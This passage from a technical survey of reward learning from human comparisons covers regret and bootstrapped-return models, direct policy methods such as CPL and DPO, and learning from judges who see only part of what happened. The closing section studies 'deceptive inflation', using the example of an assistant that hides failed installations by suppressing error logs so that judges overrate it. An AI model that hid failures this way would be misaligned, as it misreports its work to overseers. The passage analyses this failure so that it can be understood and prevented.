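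Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. They compared agents that treated the estimates as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest estimate in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the best total available from a loop correctly predicted which agent would do better.

A partial remedy is to extend clips past the end of the episode with steps that always have a reward of 0. Comparing these clips with others helps determine the overall level of the estimates. In the experiments, this moved the highest estimate in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Giving all episodes the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did, removes the incentive to prolong or shorten them. Taking the action with the highest estimated advantage avoids the problem entirely, since adding a constant doesn't change which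 action is highest. Contrastive preference learning, a later method that learns a policy without a reward model, also builds on the regret model.

The 2023 paper applies the same reasoning to chatbots. Companies usually train them to maximise the score of each reply on its own, as if the rest of the conversation didn't matter. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but correct if it is an advantage, because an advantage already accounts for later consequences.

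All the preferences in these experiments came from a program that followed the regret model. The explanation also holds only while the environment stays the same. If someone opened a door from the dead end straight to the goal, the robot's best route under the true reward would be through that door, but the old advantages would still penalise every step in that direction.

### Separating goals from beliefs

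Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that the regret model requires judges to have correct beliefs about the environment. Suppose a robot is in a corridor of seven squares with treasure at the right-hand end, where each step again subtracts one point. The robot starts on the second square from the left. In clip A it takes one step left, and in clip B it takes two steps right. Two judges with the same goal compare the clips. One knows that the left wall is solid and prefers B. The other believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, very close to the treasure, and prefers A.

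If a learner assumes that judges compare clips by regret, and correctly treats the wall as solid, it can fit the second judge's answers only by assigning a reward to the left-hand end. The robot would then go there and push against the wall.

The alternative is to score a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is its partial return plus the judge's own estimate V of what will follow:

score = r₀ + … + r_{H−1} + V(s_H)

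The first judge scores A at −1 − 6 = −7 and B at −2 − 3 = −5, and picks B 88% of the time. The second judge thinks the treasure is one step away after A, and so scores A at −1 − 1 = −2. This judge still scores B at −5, and picks A 95% of the time.

The learner fits r and V separately. When two clips end in the same state, V cancels and the judge's answer depends only on the rewards. The learner can then infer V from the other pairs. The second judge's false belief makes the fitted V far too high at the left-hand end, while r is the same for both judges. The agent can then discard V and plan with r and its own knowledge of the environment.

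The same separation matters when beliefs are correct. A chess player may prefer clips in which the opponent loses the queen, because that usually leads to a win. A learner that assumes partial return would treat capturing queens as valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) also uses the bootstrapped model, with rewards that depend only on the state.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the separation works under two axioms. The first is that a reward function can represent the judge's preferences over complete futures, including uncertain ones. The second is that the judge prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. This imagined future must not depend on the clip in the long run. That rules out, for example, a belief that one turn leaves the robot stuck forever while another leads it to a permanent home. If both axioms hold,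 some pair of functions r and V fits the judge's preferences between clips, and the r in any such pair correctly represents the judge's goals.

In a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, two judges with these opposite beliefs about the walls led the learner to the same reward function. The learner needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, over eight times as many as in the delivery study. Learning was slower when V was large compared with the rewards, and faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state.

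The next table shows whether a learner with unlimited data is sure to recover the judge's goals. The results for judges who use regret apply when the learner knows how the environment works.

| How the judge chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
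| Regret, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption, since it includes partial return as the special case in which V is 0 everywhere. But it doesn't help if people judge by regret and have false beliefs. So it matters whether people consider how good the starting position was, which regret includes and bootstrapped return leaves out. The only human evidence on this comes from the delivery study, in which Knox and colleagues also tried a score that combined the partial return with V\* at the end of the clip. The regret model learned rewards that were at least as good. Marklund and Van Roy tested their model only on simulated judges, and they assume that the judge sees everything in the clip.

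### Teaching people to fit the model

Another approach is to choose a preference model and get people to follow it. The 2017 contractors had already been told to ignore how an agent got into its situation, but nobody measured the effect. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues measured this kind of influence with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They kept the rewards the same and varied only how people learned to compare clips or what they saw and read while comparing them.

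In the first experiment, some participants saw each clip's partial return on screen and others saw its regret, but neither group was told to use the number. Each group had about 40 people. Both groups' answers fitted the model they had been shown significantly better than a control group's answers did, and the learned rewards led to good driving more often. The experiment shows that people can be influenced, but the method isn't practical, because anyone who can display these numbers already knows the reward.

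The second experiment taught one group of ten people to calculate partial return and another ten to calculate regret, and let both groups practise. Each group's answers again shifted significantly towards the model it had learned. Training in regret improved the learned rewards, but training in partial return made them worse. The team attributes this to the information that partial return can't reveal. If so, training people to follow a model helps only when the model's answers contain the necessary information.

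To be useful in practice, the training would have to carry over to tasks whose reward is unknown. The team therefore trained more people on the delivery game and then asked them about a spaceship game with different rewards. Training in partial return still shifted their answers, but training in regret did not. The regret group reported more trouble concentrating. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people's answers already fitted regret better than trained people's answers fitted partial return.

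The easiest way to influence what people judge is to change the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but significant shift towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant shift towards regret. The learned rewards improved in both cases. Each group had nine people.

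In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the team asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They meant to draw attention to the actual outcome, including luck, but the only significant shift in people's answers was towards regret, which ignores luck.

Showing people numbers and training them both had clear effects in the original game, but the evidence that wording had an effect is weaker. All the answers in each of the smaller groups came from nine or ten people, so a few unusual participants could have changed the results.

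### Mistakes that depend on the clips

Someone who judges by regret seems to make mistakes when the learner assumes partial return. These apparent mistakes depend on where the clips start and end, so they are not random. Most methods for handling bad answers nevertheless assume that every answer is equally likely to be wrong, as was the case with B-Pref's error-prone teacher.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, examine what happens when this assumption fails. If N(A, B) is the chance that the teacher reverses the correct answer for a particular pair, and P is the probability that a reliable teacher prefers A, the unreliable teacher prefers A with probability

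P(1 − N) + (1 − P)N

N is the same for every pair under uniform noise but varies with the content of the clips under feature-dependent noise. Li and colleagues simulated teachers who tended to make mistakes when two clips looked alike, when one robot used much more force in its joints than the other, or when the current reward model gave both clips nearly the same score. They also combined these conditions.

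The main test used RIME, which removes or reverses answers that strongly contradict the reward model's predictions. The table shows the average return over five runs when 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Where the mistakes fell | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| On random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| On similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| On pairs the reward model scored alike | 498 | 182 | 195 |
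| On pairs that were both | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Clip-dependent mistakes did more damage than random ones for HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but no more, and often less, for Walker. RIME has trouble finding a wrong answer when the reward model made no clear prediction that the answer could contradict. Results varied by more than 100 points between runs in most cases, so any single difference is uncertain.

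Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods, including PEBBLE, that don't try to remove bad answers. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the tests on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. They take this to suggest that removing noise can backfire. But if all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah result counts clearly against RIME.

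Some clip-dependent mistakes are fairly harmless. When a small vision-language model judged pairs of images from a pole-balancing task, it was wrong 46% of the time, yet the agent still learned. The agent's return was −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of answers was wrong at random. Most of the model's mistakes were about nearly identical images, where choosing the wrong one hardly affects the reward. In a harder task, a robot arm had to push a ball into a goal, and the ball was sometimes almost hidden behind the goal. Vision-language models of three sizes were wrong about 30% to 46% of the time, and none of the agents learned the task. It is still unknown whether people make mistakes in similar patterns, since all the teachers in this study were programs or AI models.

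## Learning a policy from comparisons without a reward model, from 2023

If people judge clips by regret, a network fitted to their choices already indicates which action is best in each state, so a reinforcement learning stage seems unnecessary. From 2023, several teams dropped the reward model and trained the policy directly on the comparisons.

Researchers also had practical reasons to drop the reward model. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, count up to four networks in a typical two-stage system: a reward model, one or two critics that estimate the long-term value of each action, and a policy. The critics learn from the reward model and the policy learns from the critics, so errors build up. In Hejna and Sadigh's tests, stopping the reward model's training too early or too late made the agent worse, and finding the right moment usually requires extra comparisons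 held back for checking. The reinforcement learning stage can also be unstable, because critics learn partly from their own estimates.

### From the regret model to a loss on the policy

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, derive a loss that contains only the policy. The derivation of contrastive preference learning (CPL) has five steps:

1. Give the agent a bonus for being unpredictable, so that it maximises the expected sum of γᵗ(r − α log π(a | s)). The temperature α sets the size of the bonus. Researchers call this maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.
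2. The best policy now favours good actions without ruling out the others. It takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q\*(s, a)/α), where Q\* is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards.
3. The value of the state, V\*(s), equals α times the logarithm of the sum of these exponentials. Dividing by the sum therefore gives π\*(a | s) = exp((Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s))/α).
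4. The difference Q\* − V\* is the optimal advantage A\*, so A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s).
5. In the regret model, the chance of preferring a clip depends on the difference between the two clips' summed advantages. Replacing each advantage with α log π leaves a loss with no reward or value in it:

L = −log σ( α Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁺ | sₜ⁺) − α Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁻ | sₜ⁻) )

Here σ is the logistic curve, the plus marks the preferred clip and the minus marks the other.

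Suppose two actions have Q-values of 3 and 1, and α is 1. V\* is then 3.13, the advantages are −0.13 and −2.13, and the policy takes the actions 88% and 12% of the time. The log-probabilities sum to about −0.25 for a clip with two good actions and −4.25 for a clip with two bad ones, so the model predicts that the judge picks the first clip 98% of the time. Training starts from the judge's actual choices and adjusts the policy's probabilities until they predict those choices.

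The substitution also determines the overall level of the advantages. Leaving that level undetermined had made some robots step back and forth forever. A reward network could just as well learn 1.5 and −0.5 for these two actions, but a policy can't, because those values would correspond to probabilities of 448% and 61%.

CPL provably recovers the optimal policy if it has unlimited answers from judges who follow the regret model. Hejna and colleagues also prove that CPL learns the optimal policy for *some* reward function, however few answers it has. This second guarantee is weak because their proof uses α log π as the reward, where π is the learned policy, and any policy, even one that acts at random, is optimal for the reward built from it in this way.

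### Direct preference optimisation as the one-step case

A language model that receives one judgement per response in effect takes one action per episode. The advantage of response y to prompt x is r(x, y) − V\*(x). Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so V\* cancels, and comparing them by regret is the same as comparing them by reward.

Now replace the bonus for unpredictability with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model ρ. Step 4 becomes r(x, y) − V\*(x) = β log(π\*(y | x)/ρ(y | x)), and the loss is

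L = −log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x)/ρ(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/ρ(y⁻ | x)) )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. If training doubles the probability of one response and halves that of another, and β is 1, the tuned model's implied prediction is that people prefer the first 80% of the time. DPO became popular because it needs only the model being trained, a copy of the original model and a set of comparisons, although it can over-optimise much as reinforcement learning does.

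Reversing the argument extends DPO to several steps, and this version could tune a chatbot on whole conversations. Hejna and colleagues knew of no data set of multi-step preferences for language models at the time.

### Reading the reward off the Q-function

Hejna and Sadigh's method, inverse preference learning (IPL), still assumes that people judge by partial return, and it still learns values. It removes only the reward network. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so for a fixed policy the reward is

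r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]

If Q is 10, the next state is worth 9 and γ is 0.99, the implied reward is 1.09. IPL puts the expression for the implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts Q until the implied rewards predict the answers. Between these adjustments, it updates V to reflect the best behaviour under the current Q.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how clips of equal length compare, so the comparisons don't fix the level of the rewards. Drift in that level is dangerous here because, with γ at 0.99, one extra point per step adds 100 to every Q-value. IPL therefore penalises large implied rewards. Without the penalty, its score on one Hopper data set fell from 74 to 10. A remaining weakness is that the implied reward and the policy change at the same time, and on some tasks performance peaked early and then declined.

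### Staying close to the preferred clips

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, start from a simpler idea: a good policy should act more like the preferred clip than like the rejected one. Their method, DPPO, takes the states in a clip, measures how far the policy's actions would be from the recorded ones, and averages these distances. It then maximises

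log [ exp(−d⁺) / (exp(−d⁺) + exp(−λd⁻)) ]

where d⁺ is the distance to the preferred clip and d⁻ the distance to the other. With λ = 1, distances of 0.2 and 0.6 would score the same as distances of 5.2 and 5.6, so the policy could wander far from both clips. A λ below 1 lowers the score when both distances grow.

CPL borrowed this device because its loss has a similar gap. Suppose a state offers three actions and the judge has compared only the first two, preferring each equally often. A policy with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% fits these answers as well as one with 10%, 10% and 80%, which mostly takes the unjudged action. Multiplying the rejected clip's log-probabilities by λ = 0.5 favors the first policy. With α = 1, its loss is 0.88, compared with 1.43 for the second.

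DPPO needs no theory of how people judge, but it has no proof that the policy it finds is optimal.

### Results against two-stage methods

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL mainly on six Meta-World tasks. They recorded agents that succeeded about half the time and cut the recordings into clips of 64 steps. A synthetic teacher compared the clips by regret, which it could calculate only because the team had already trained another agent to solve each task. The two-stage baseline fitted a reward model and then ran an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows success rates from the October 2023 preprint, averaged over the six tasks.

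| Observations and comparisons | Imitating preferred clips | Two-stage | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| States; every pair among 2,500 clips | 51.3% | 56.2% | 66.6% |
| Images; every pair among 2,500 clips | 53.3% | 61.5% | 64.5% |
| States; 10,000 pairs from 20,000 clips | 51.4% | 63.1% | 67.9% |
| Images; 10,000 pairs from 20,000 clips | 53.9% | 64.9% | 65.4% |

CPL's lead is largest when all pairs of the 2,500 clips are compared, which takes more than three million comparisons. A person who sorted the clips efficiently would still need to answer about 25,000 questions. With images and fewer comparisons, the lead almost disappears. The teacher also followed the model of judgement that CPL assumes. The saving in computation is clearer, since on images CPL trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5, with less than a quarter of the parameters.

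The results are less favourable with human answers. All the methods in the next table learned from the same answers, 100 or 500 per data set, which Kim and colleagues had collected for the *Preference Transformer*. That method's scores appear as ranges because three papers report different figures for it. The tuned reward model is Hejna and Sadigh's two-stage baseline, which uses an ordinary memoryless network.

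| Data set | Tuned reward model | Preference Transformer | IPL | DPPO | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, recorded during training | 70 | 60–85 | 74 | 73 | 72 |
| Hopper, partly expert | 103 | 68–87 | 75 | 107 | 109 |
| Walker, recorded during training | 69 | 43–77 | 60 | 51 | 48 |
| Walker, partly expert | 109 | 110 | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| Average | 88 | 70–88 | 79 | 85 | 85 |

No method without a reward model beat the tuned reward model on average. The figures for the *Preference Transformer* alone differ by more than the averages of the other methods do, so a small lead is weak evidence that one method is better. Kim and colleagues had reported an average of only 62 for a memoryless reward model on these data sets, but Hejna and Sadigh reached 88 by tuning the training carefully and also training on random parts of each clip. Much of the apparent advantage of a more elaborate reward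 model may therefore have come from a weak baseline.

The two-stage methods outperform CPL and DPPO most clearly on the Walker data recorded during training. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the preference answers for this data don't follow the regret model, because one person gave them all using rules planned in advance. But DPPO, which doesn't assume regret, did about as badly as CPL. Another possible reason is that neither method learns values, which can help an agent combine good segments from different runs.

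DPPO did best on a task with many joints, controlling a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom that holds a pen. It scored 76, compared with 48 for the *Preference Transformer* and 53 for the same reinforcement learning algorithm with the true reward. An and colleagues suggest that learning values is harder when there are many ways to act.

Which method scores higher also depends on the number of answers. On five Meta-World tasks with a synthetic teacher, Hejna and Sadigh's reward model averaged 44% with 500 answers, and IPL averaged 41%. With 4,000 answers, IPL averaged 63% and the reward model 60%.

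### Judging how the current policy will carry on

The regret model assumes that judges know the best possible behaviour. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) makes a weaker assumption, that judges go by a discounted form of bootstrapped return, which estimates the future by what the policy being shown will go on to earn. This puts the model between partial return and regret. Suppose a robot stops right in front of its goal but always turns away at the last moment. A judge who goes by regret credits it for reaching a good position, while the judge in *SP3O* expects it to turn away again.

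In each round, SP3O runs the current policy, cuts the runs into clips and has every pair compared many times. It converts the share of wins into a difference in score by inverting the logistic function. Then it makes the actions in winning clips more likely and those in losing clips less likely, in proportion to the difference, and limits how far the policy can move in one update. A clip may win only because it started in a better state, but this advantage averages out when the pairs are random. Assmus and colleagues prove that, at the start of each round, the expected update points in the same direction as one calculated from the policy's true return. The proof covers stochastic environments and clips that start in different states.

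They also show how long the clips should be. If judges watch N steps in total, in clips of L steps, and misjudge the future by at most ν, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most, with probability 1 − δ,

(1/(1 − γ)) √(L log(2/δ)/N) + γᴸ⁻¹ν

With γ = 0.99, lengthening clips from 5 to 50 steps reduces the second term by 36%, because less depends on the judge's guess. But it roughly triples the first term, because the same viewing time covers fewer clips. In tests with a simulated running robot, the best clip length increased with viewing time, as the formula predicts.

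On three simulated robots, SP3O with a suitable clip length outperformed three other methods without reward models when episodes were long. Assmus and colleagues didn't compare it with a two-stage method. The teacher gave 50 answers per pair and based its estimate of the future on what actually happened next. With episodes of 1,000 steps and clips of 20, a training run would use about 11 million answers. The team acknowledges that SP3O suits only tasks where feedback is easy to get, and suggests learning a preference model as one way to reduce the number of answers needed from people.

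### Preferences that no reward can express

All the methods so far assume that some hidden score explains the answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) allows cyclic preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. These can arise when a judge prefers whichever behaviour is better on two of three criteria, such as a robot's position, speed and stability. In the paper's "Markov decision contest", a function M gives the margin by which one state-action pair is preferred to another. The best policy is one that no other policy beats on average over an infinitely long run, which is the von Neumann winner again, applied to single steps.

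Earlier work on such preferences looked for policies that depend on the whole history. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that here a policy can ignore the history if it may choose actions at random. The margins depend only on the share of time the agent spends on each combination of state and action, and a memoryless policy can achieve any long-run shares that a policy with memory can. The proof assumes that the agent sees the state and that, under any fixed rule, it ends up circulating in the same set of states wherever it started.

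The algorithm, Hedged Policy Iteration, scores each step by its average margin over the steps the current policy usually takes. It estimates the long-term value of these scores and shifts the policy towards better actions. The scores are in effect a reward, which the algorithm recalculates as the policy changes.

The team tested their algorithm against an earlier one called SPPO on 13 simulated control tasks with up to 2,048 steps per episode. In 12 tasks, its range of likely results was above SPPO's or overlapped with it. Two equally good algorithms would also produce overlaps, so this count is weak evidence for the team's conclusion that theirs learns significantly faster. In 11 tasks, the margin was the difference between two true rewards, which contains much more information than a yes-or-no answer. A further test replaced the given margins with preference models learned from recorded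 data, and the team reports similar gains. This is closer to learning from people, but it brings back a learned model that can be wrong about behaviour absent from its training data.

### Learning a new task from a few comparisons

The methods above learn each task from scratch. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) train a single transformer on many related tasks. For a new task, the transformer receives a small set of comparisons as part of its input and uses them to choose actions, without any change to its weights. The comparisons can be between two actions at each step or between two complete trajectories.

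In the simplest version, the transformer learns to predict the best action in a given state from the comparisons for that task. It needs no rewards, but training requires the best actions, so the training tasks usually have to be solved already. Dong and colleagues therefore add training methods that need only comparisons. They report that the resulting agents handle new tasks in choosing between options, navigation and robot control about as well as similar agents trained with rewards.

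A few answers can be enough because the new tasks come from the same family as the old ones. If the agent has learned to walk to many different places, a comparison only has to indicate where to go this time. The approach may not reduce the total number of comparisons, since Dong and colleagues describe it as spreading a similar number over many training tasks.

### What a separate score is good for

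A reward model can label behaviour that nobody has compared. PEBBLE used its reward model to recalculate the rewards of all its past steps after each batch of answers. CPL and DPPO can learn only from pairs with an answer, which is a serious handicap when people have given just a few hundred answers. In the tests with human answers, both teams therefore first trained a network to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer, and used it to label many more pairs. This network gives no rewards for single steps, so it avoids the problem of dividing the credit among them. However, it must still be trained before the policy, and errors in its labels can carry over to the policy.

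Researchers can also inspect a reward model before an agent acts on it, for example by checking whether a crash scores lower than a parked car. A policy trained by CPL also contains scores, since α log π(a | s) estimates the advantage of each action, but they only show which actions the policy favours. Like all advantages, these scores are valid only while the environment stays the same, whereas a true reward would still be valid if it changed. In practice this benefit of a reward model is limited, since the frozen reward models from 2018 couldn't reliably train a second agent even on the same Atari game.

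A direct method is most attractive when comparisons are plentiful, the recorded behaviour is fairly good and the environment will stay the same. These conditions often hold when tuning a language model on existing comparisons, but usually not when training a robot from a few hundred human comparisons and a large store of unlabelled experience.

### Replacing the state with the history

The derivation of CPL assumes that the policy observes the state, because A\*(s, a) and π(a | s) must refer to the same s. IPL needs the state to calculate the value of the next state, and the proofs for SP3O and for decision contests need it too. In Meta-World, the goal's position is normally hidden from the agent, but Hejna and colleagues made it visible in their tests of CPL because they found this necessary to get good regret-based labels. DPO avoids the problem because its prompt contains the whole text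 so far.

A simple fix, in principle, is to use the complete history h of observations and actions as the state, since it contains everything the agent could know. Step 4 then becomes A\*(h, a) = α log π\*(a | h). The policy needs a memory, and each clip must come with a record of everything that preceded it, even if the judge watches only the clip. Using one network would also remove a mismatch that Hejna and Sadigh criticise, in which a reward model with memory trains a policy without memory.

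But the proofs become harder to apply. With two possible observations and two actions, there are more than 500,000 possible histories by the tenth observation, and CPL's proof assumes answers about all of them. The result on decision contests would no longer hold as stated, because a growing history never returns to an earlier value.

CPL can also learn the wrong policy when the judge knows more than the robot. Suppose a robot's goal is on the left in 80% of episodes and on the right in the rest. The robot can't see the goal at first but can look before turning, which loses 1 point, while a wrong turn loses 10. It should look, because always turning left loses 2 points on average. A judge who can see the goal and judges by regret will prefer an immediate left turn to looking in 73% of comparisons when the goal is on the left, and almost never when it is on the right. Overall, the left turn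 wins 58% of the time, so CPL with α = 1 would train the robot to turn left without looking. A reward model that sees the goal during training could score the two situations separately, and reinforcement learning would then average over them. A policy trained directly on the comparisons can't do this, because its only input is what the robot has observed.

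## When the person comparing sees only part of what happened, from 2024

In the earlier robot example, the judge could see the goal but the robot couldn't. Training fails in a different way when the agent sees more than the judge. Users of an AI assistant, for instance, may see its final answer but not the web pages it read, or a log file but not everything that happened on the computer. Lang and colleagues worked out what an agent learns from judges who see only part of what happened.

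### Learning how behaviour looks

In this model, the agent sees the full state at every step, but the judge sees only observations o. The judge compares expected returns under a belief B(τ | o), the probability the judge assigns to τ being the true trajectory given o. This belief doesn't have to be accurate, and could come from careful reasoning or from habit.

Standard training ignores the belief. It attaches each answer to the trajectory that really happened, as if the judge had seen all of it. If each state always looks the same to the judge, unlimited comparisons lead it to the function

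G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | o) G(τ′)

up to a constant, where o is what the judge sees of τ and the sum runs over all trajectories τ′. Trajectories that look the same get the same score, whatever their true returns, and the agent learns to produce whatever looks best. Training a policy directly on the comparisons, as DPO and IPL do, leads to the same problem.

Suppose an assistant has to install two programs, the second of which requires the first, and the judge reads only the log. Installing the first program adds 1 to the return, and installing the second adds another 10. A failed attempt at the second subtracts 5. The assistant can suppress error messages, which subtracts a further 1 if the installation fails. When the log mentions only the first program, the judge considers it equally likely that the assistant stopped there or hid a failure.

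| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Return the judge expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program only | One success | 1 | −2 |
| Both programs | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| Second failed, error logged | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
| Second failed, error suppressed | One success | −5 | −2 |

If the second installation works half the time, attempting it openly is worth 3.5 on average. Attempting it with errors suppressed is worth 3 but appears to the judge to be worth 4.5, so an agent trained on the judge's answers will suppress errors. The agent would stop if the judge were more than five-sixths sure that a missing message meant a hidden failure, because the incomplete log would then look worse than an admitted error. In simulations, the learned policy switched at exactly this threshold.

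A judge who knew that the assistant always suppresses errors would interpret the missing message correctly, and the apparent value would fall to the true value of 3. Lang and colleagues prove that the apparent and true values always agree for a perfect reasoner who knows the policy. Such a judge could answer correctly without watching anything, but real judges are needed because nobody knows yet how the policy behaves.

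### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Two quantities measure how far appearances mislead the judge about a trajectory:

overestimation error: E⁺(τ) = max(0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ))

underestimation error: E⁻(τ) = max(0, G(τ) − G_obs(τ))

A policy's errors are the averages of the errors for the trajectories it produces. Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two failures, both relative to a truly optimal policy.

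A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the optimal policy and has a higher overestimation error. The assistant that suppresses errors has an average overestimation error of 1.5, while open installation has none. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, because it follows a usage in which deception means systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth.

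A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower underestimation error than the optimal policy but also a lower true return. It gives up value to avoid a bad impression, like a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done and leaves no time to plan next week's. Suppose the second installation works only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the first. If the judge is 90% sure that a short log means a failure was hidden, stopping appears to be worth −4.4. An open attempt is worth −2.5, and the judge values it correctly. The trained assistant therefore attempts the second installation, which will probably fail, so that the judge can see it isn't hiding a failure.

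At least one of these failures must appear whenever training picks a policy that isn't truly optimal and the optimal policy used for comparison doesn't look best. The theorem assumes deterministic observations, so that standard training learns G_obs. The result holds because a policy's apparent value equals its true value plus its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. If the trained policy looks better than the optimal one but is worse, it must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

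The theorem classifies failures but doesn't predict how often they occur or how severe they are. An optimal policy can look better than it is, so overestimation alone doesn't prove that training went wrong. An agent may also exploit events outside its control, by hiding bad ones or giving up reward to reveal good ones.

Both failures can occur together. In a second version of the installation task, the log records errors but not successes, unless the assistant switches on detailed logging, which the user dislikes. A trusting judge takes the lack of an entry to mean that the second program is installed, so the assistant can stop after installing the first. With a distrustful judge, the assistant switches on detailed logging.

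### When two outcomes look the same

Standard training goes wrong partly because it uses the wrong model of the judge. A learner given the judge's beliefs about what they didn't see could put the expected returns under those beliefs into the Bradley–Terry formula and look for a return function that fits the judge's comparisons. This sometimes recovers the true returns, but not always.

Take the robot hand whose real grasps, worth 3, look just like its fake ones, worth 0, so that a judge who is 90% sure of a grasp values the picture at 2.7. If an obvious miss is also worth 0, the judge prefers the picture to a miss in 94% of comparisons. If the learner sets the miss to 0, the answers tell it only that

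0.9 × (value of a real grasp) + 0.1 × (value of a fake grasp) = 2.7

The true values of 3 and 0 satisfy this equation, but so do 2 and 9. With the second pair, the best policy is to fake every grasp. More comparisons from the same camera wouldn't help, because they only measure the weighted average more precisely. The less likely the judge considers an outcome, the more its value can change without affecting the judge's answers much.

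In general, a return function fits all of the judge's answers exactly when it has the form

G + G′ + c

where c is a constant, G′ is itself a sum of rewards for states, and the average of G′ under the judge's belief is zero for every sequence of observations. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. In the example, G′ is −1 for a real grasp and +9 for a fake one.

When the person comparing sees only part of what happened, the return itself is ambiguous, which can change which policy is best, whereas the ambiguity that remains under full observation is potential shaping, which never changes the best policy.

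Partial observation can even make a learner that models the judge's beliefs do worse than one that doesn't. Suppose two outcomes look the same to the judge and are both worth 0, while a third, clearly visible one is worth 1. Standard training gives the first two the same score and correctly picks the third. If the judge considers the first two equally likely, a learner that models this belief could assign them values of 5 and −5, which fit the judge's answers perfectly because they average to 0, and so pursue the first.

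A blurred view is much less of a problem than a blocked one. Suppose two outcomes are worth −1 and 2, and the judge sees a picture that matches the true outcome two-thirds of the time. If the judge knows this and considers the outcomes equally likely beforehand, the two possible pictures have expected values of 0 and 1. A learner that knows how reliable the view is can multiply this difference by three to recover the true gap, even if it doesn't know which picture the judge saw each time.

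Events that look identical to the judge aren't always ambiguous either, because other trajectories can supply the missing information. In the second installation task, suppose the learner sets the value of doing nothing to 0, then estimates −1 for a failed attempt at the second program alone and 0 for installing the first program and then failing at the second. A failure therefore lowers the value by 1, so the first program alone must be worth 1. If the judge values a silent log at 5.5 and is 90% sure that it means success, the value x of a silent success satisfies 0.9x + 0.1 = 5.5, so x is 6. In other environments, the learner can distinguish look-alike events by how long it takes before the judge sees something informative again.

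The calculation for the silent log works only because returns are sums of rewards. If a return model can give each trajectory any score, the learner can't apply the penalty for a failure in one trajectory to another. The return function then remains ambiguous whenever deterministic observations make two trajectories look identical. History-dependent returns are therefore harder to learn from a judge who sees only part of each trajectory, unless the learner knows something else about their structure.

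### Giving the learner the judge's belief

Lang and colleagues tested the idea in four versions of the installation tasks. They fitted a reward for each state to a synthetic judge's answers, once assuming that the judge saw everything and once accounting for what the judge actually believed. They then calculated the best policy for each learned reward.

| Situation | Best behaviour | Standard training | With the judge's belief |
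|---|---|---|---|
| Errors can be suppressed; 50% chance of success; judge 50% suspicious | Try both, log errors | Suppress errors | Suppress errors |
| Errors can be suppressed; 10% chance of success; judge 90% suspicious | Stop after the first | Try both, log errors | Stop after the first |
| Success is silent; judge trusting | Try both, ordinary log | Stop after the first | Try both, ordinary log |
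| Success is silent; judge distrustful | Try both, ordinary log | Detailed log | Try both, ordinary log |

Standard training failed in all four cases, and modelling the belief corrected three of them. In the first two, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the answers determine only an average of the two values. For this reason, the learner that modelled the belief still got the first case wrong. It got the second right, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck.

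This test used ideal conditions. The environments had only a handful of states, and the learner received the exact belief and the exact probability of each answer, whereas a real data set would contain a limited number of choices. The test confirms the mathematics but does not estimate how much the method would help with people.

The judge's belief about what happened would be the hardest thing to supply in practice, and it differs from person to person. Comparisons alone can't reveal it. A judge who values the robot's picture at 2.7 may be 90% sure of a grasp worth 3 or 45% sure of a grasp worth 6. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that how people choose can't be learned together with what they value unless the learner makes further assumptions.

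An approximate belief may be good enough if there is no ambiguity. Let ρ measure how far the assumed belief is from the true one. For small ρ, Lang and colleagues prove that the error in the learned return is at most

ρ × (size of G) × Q

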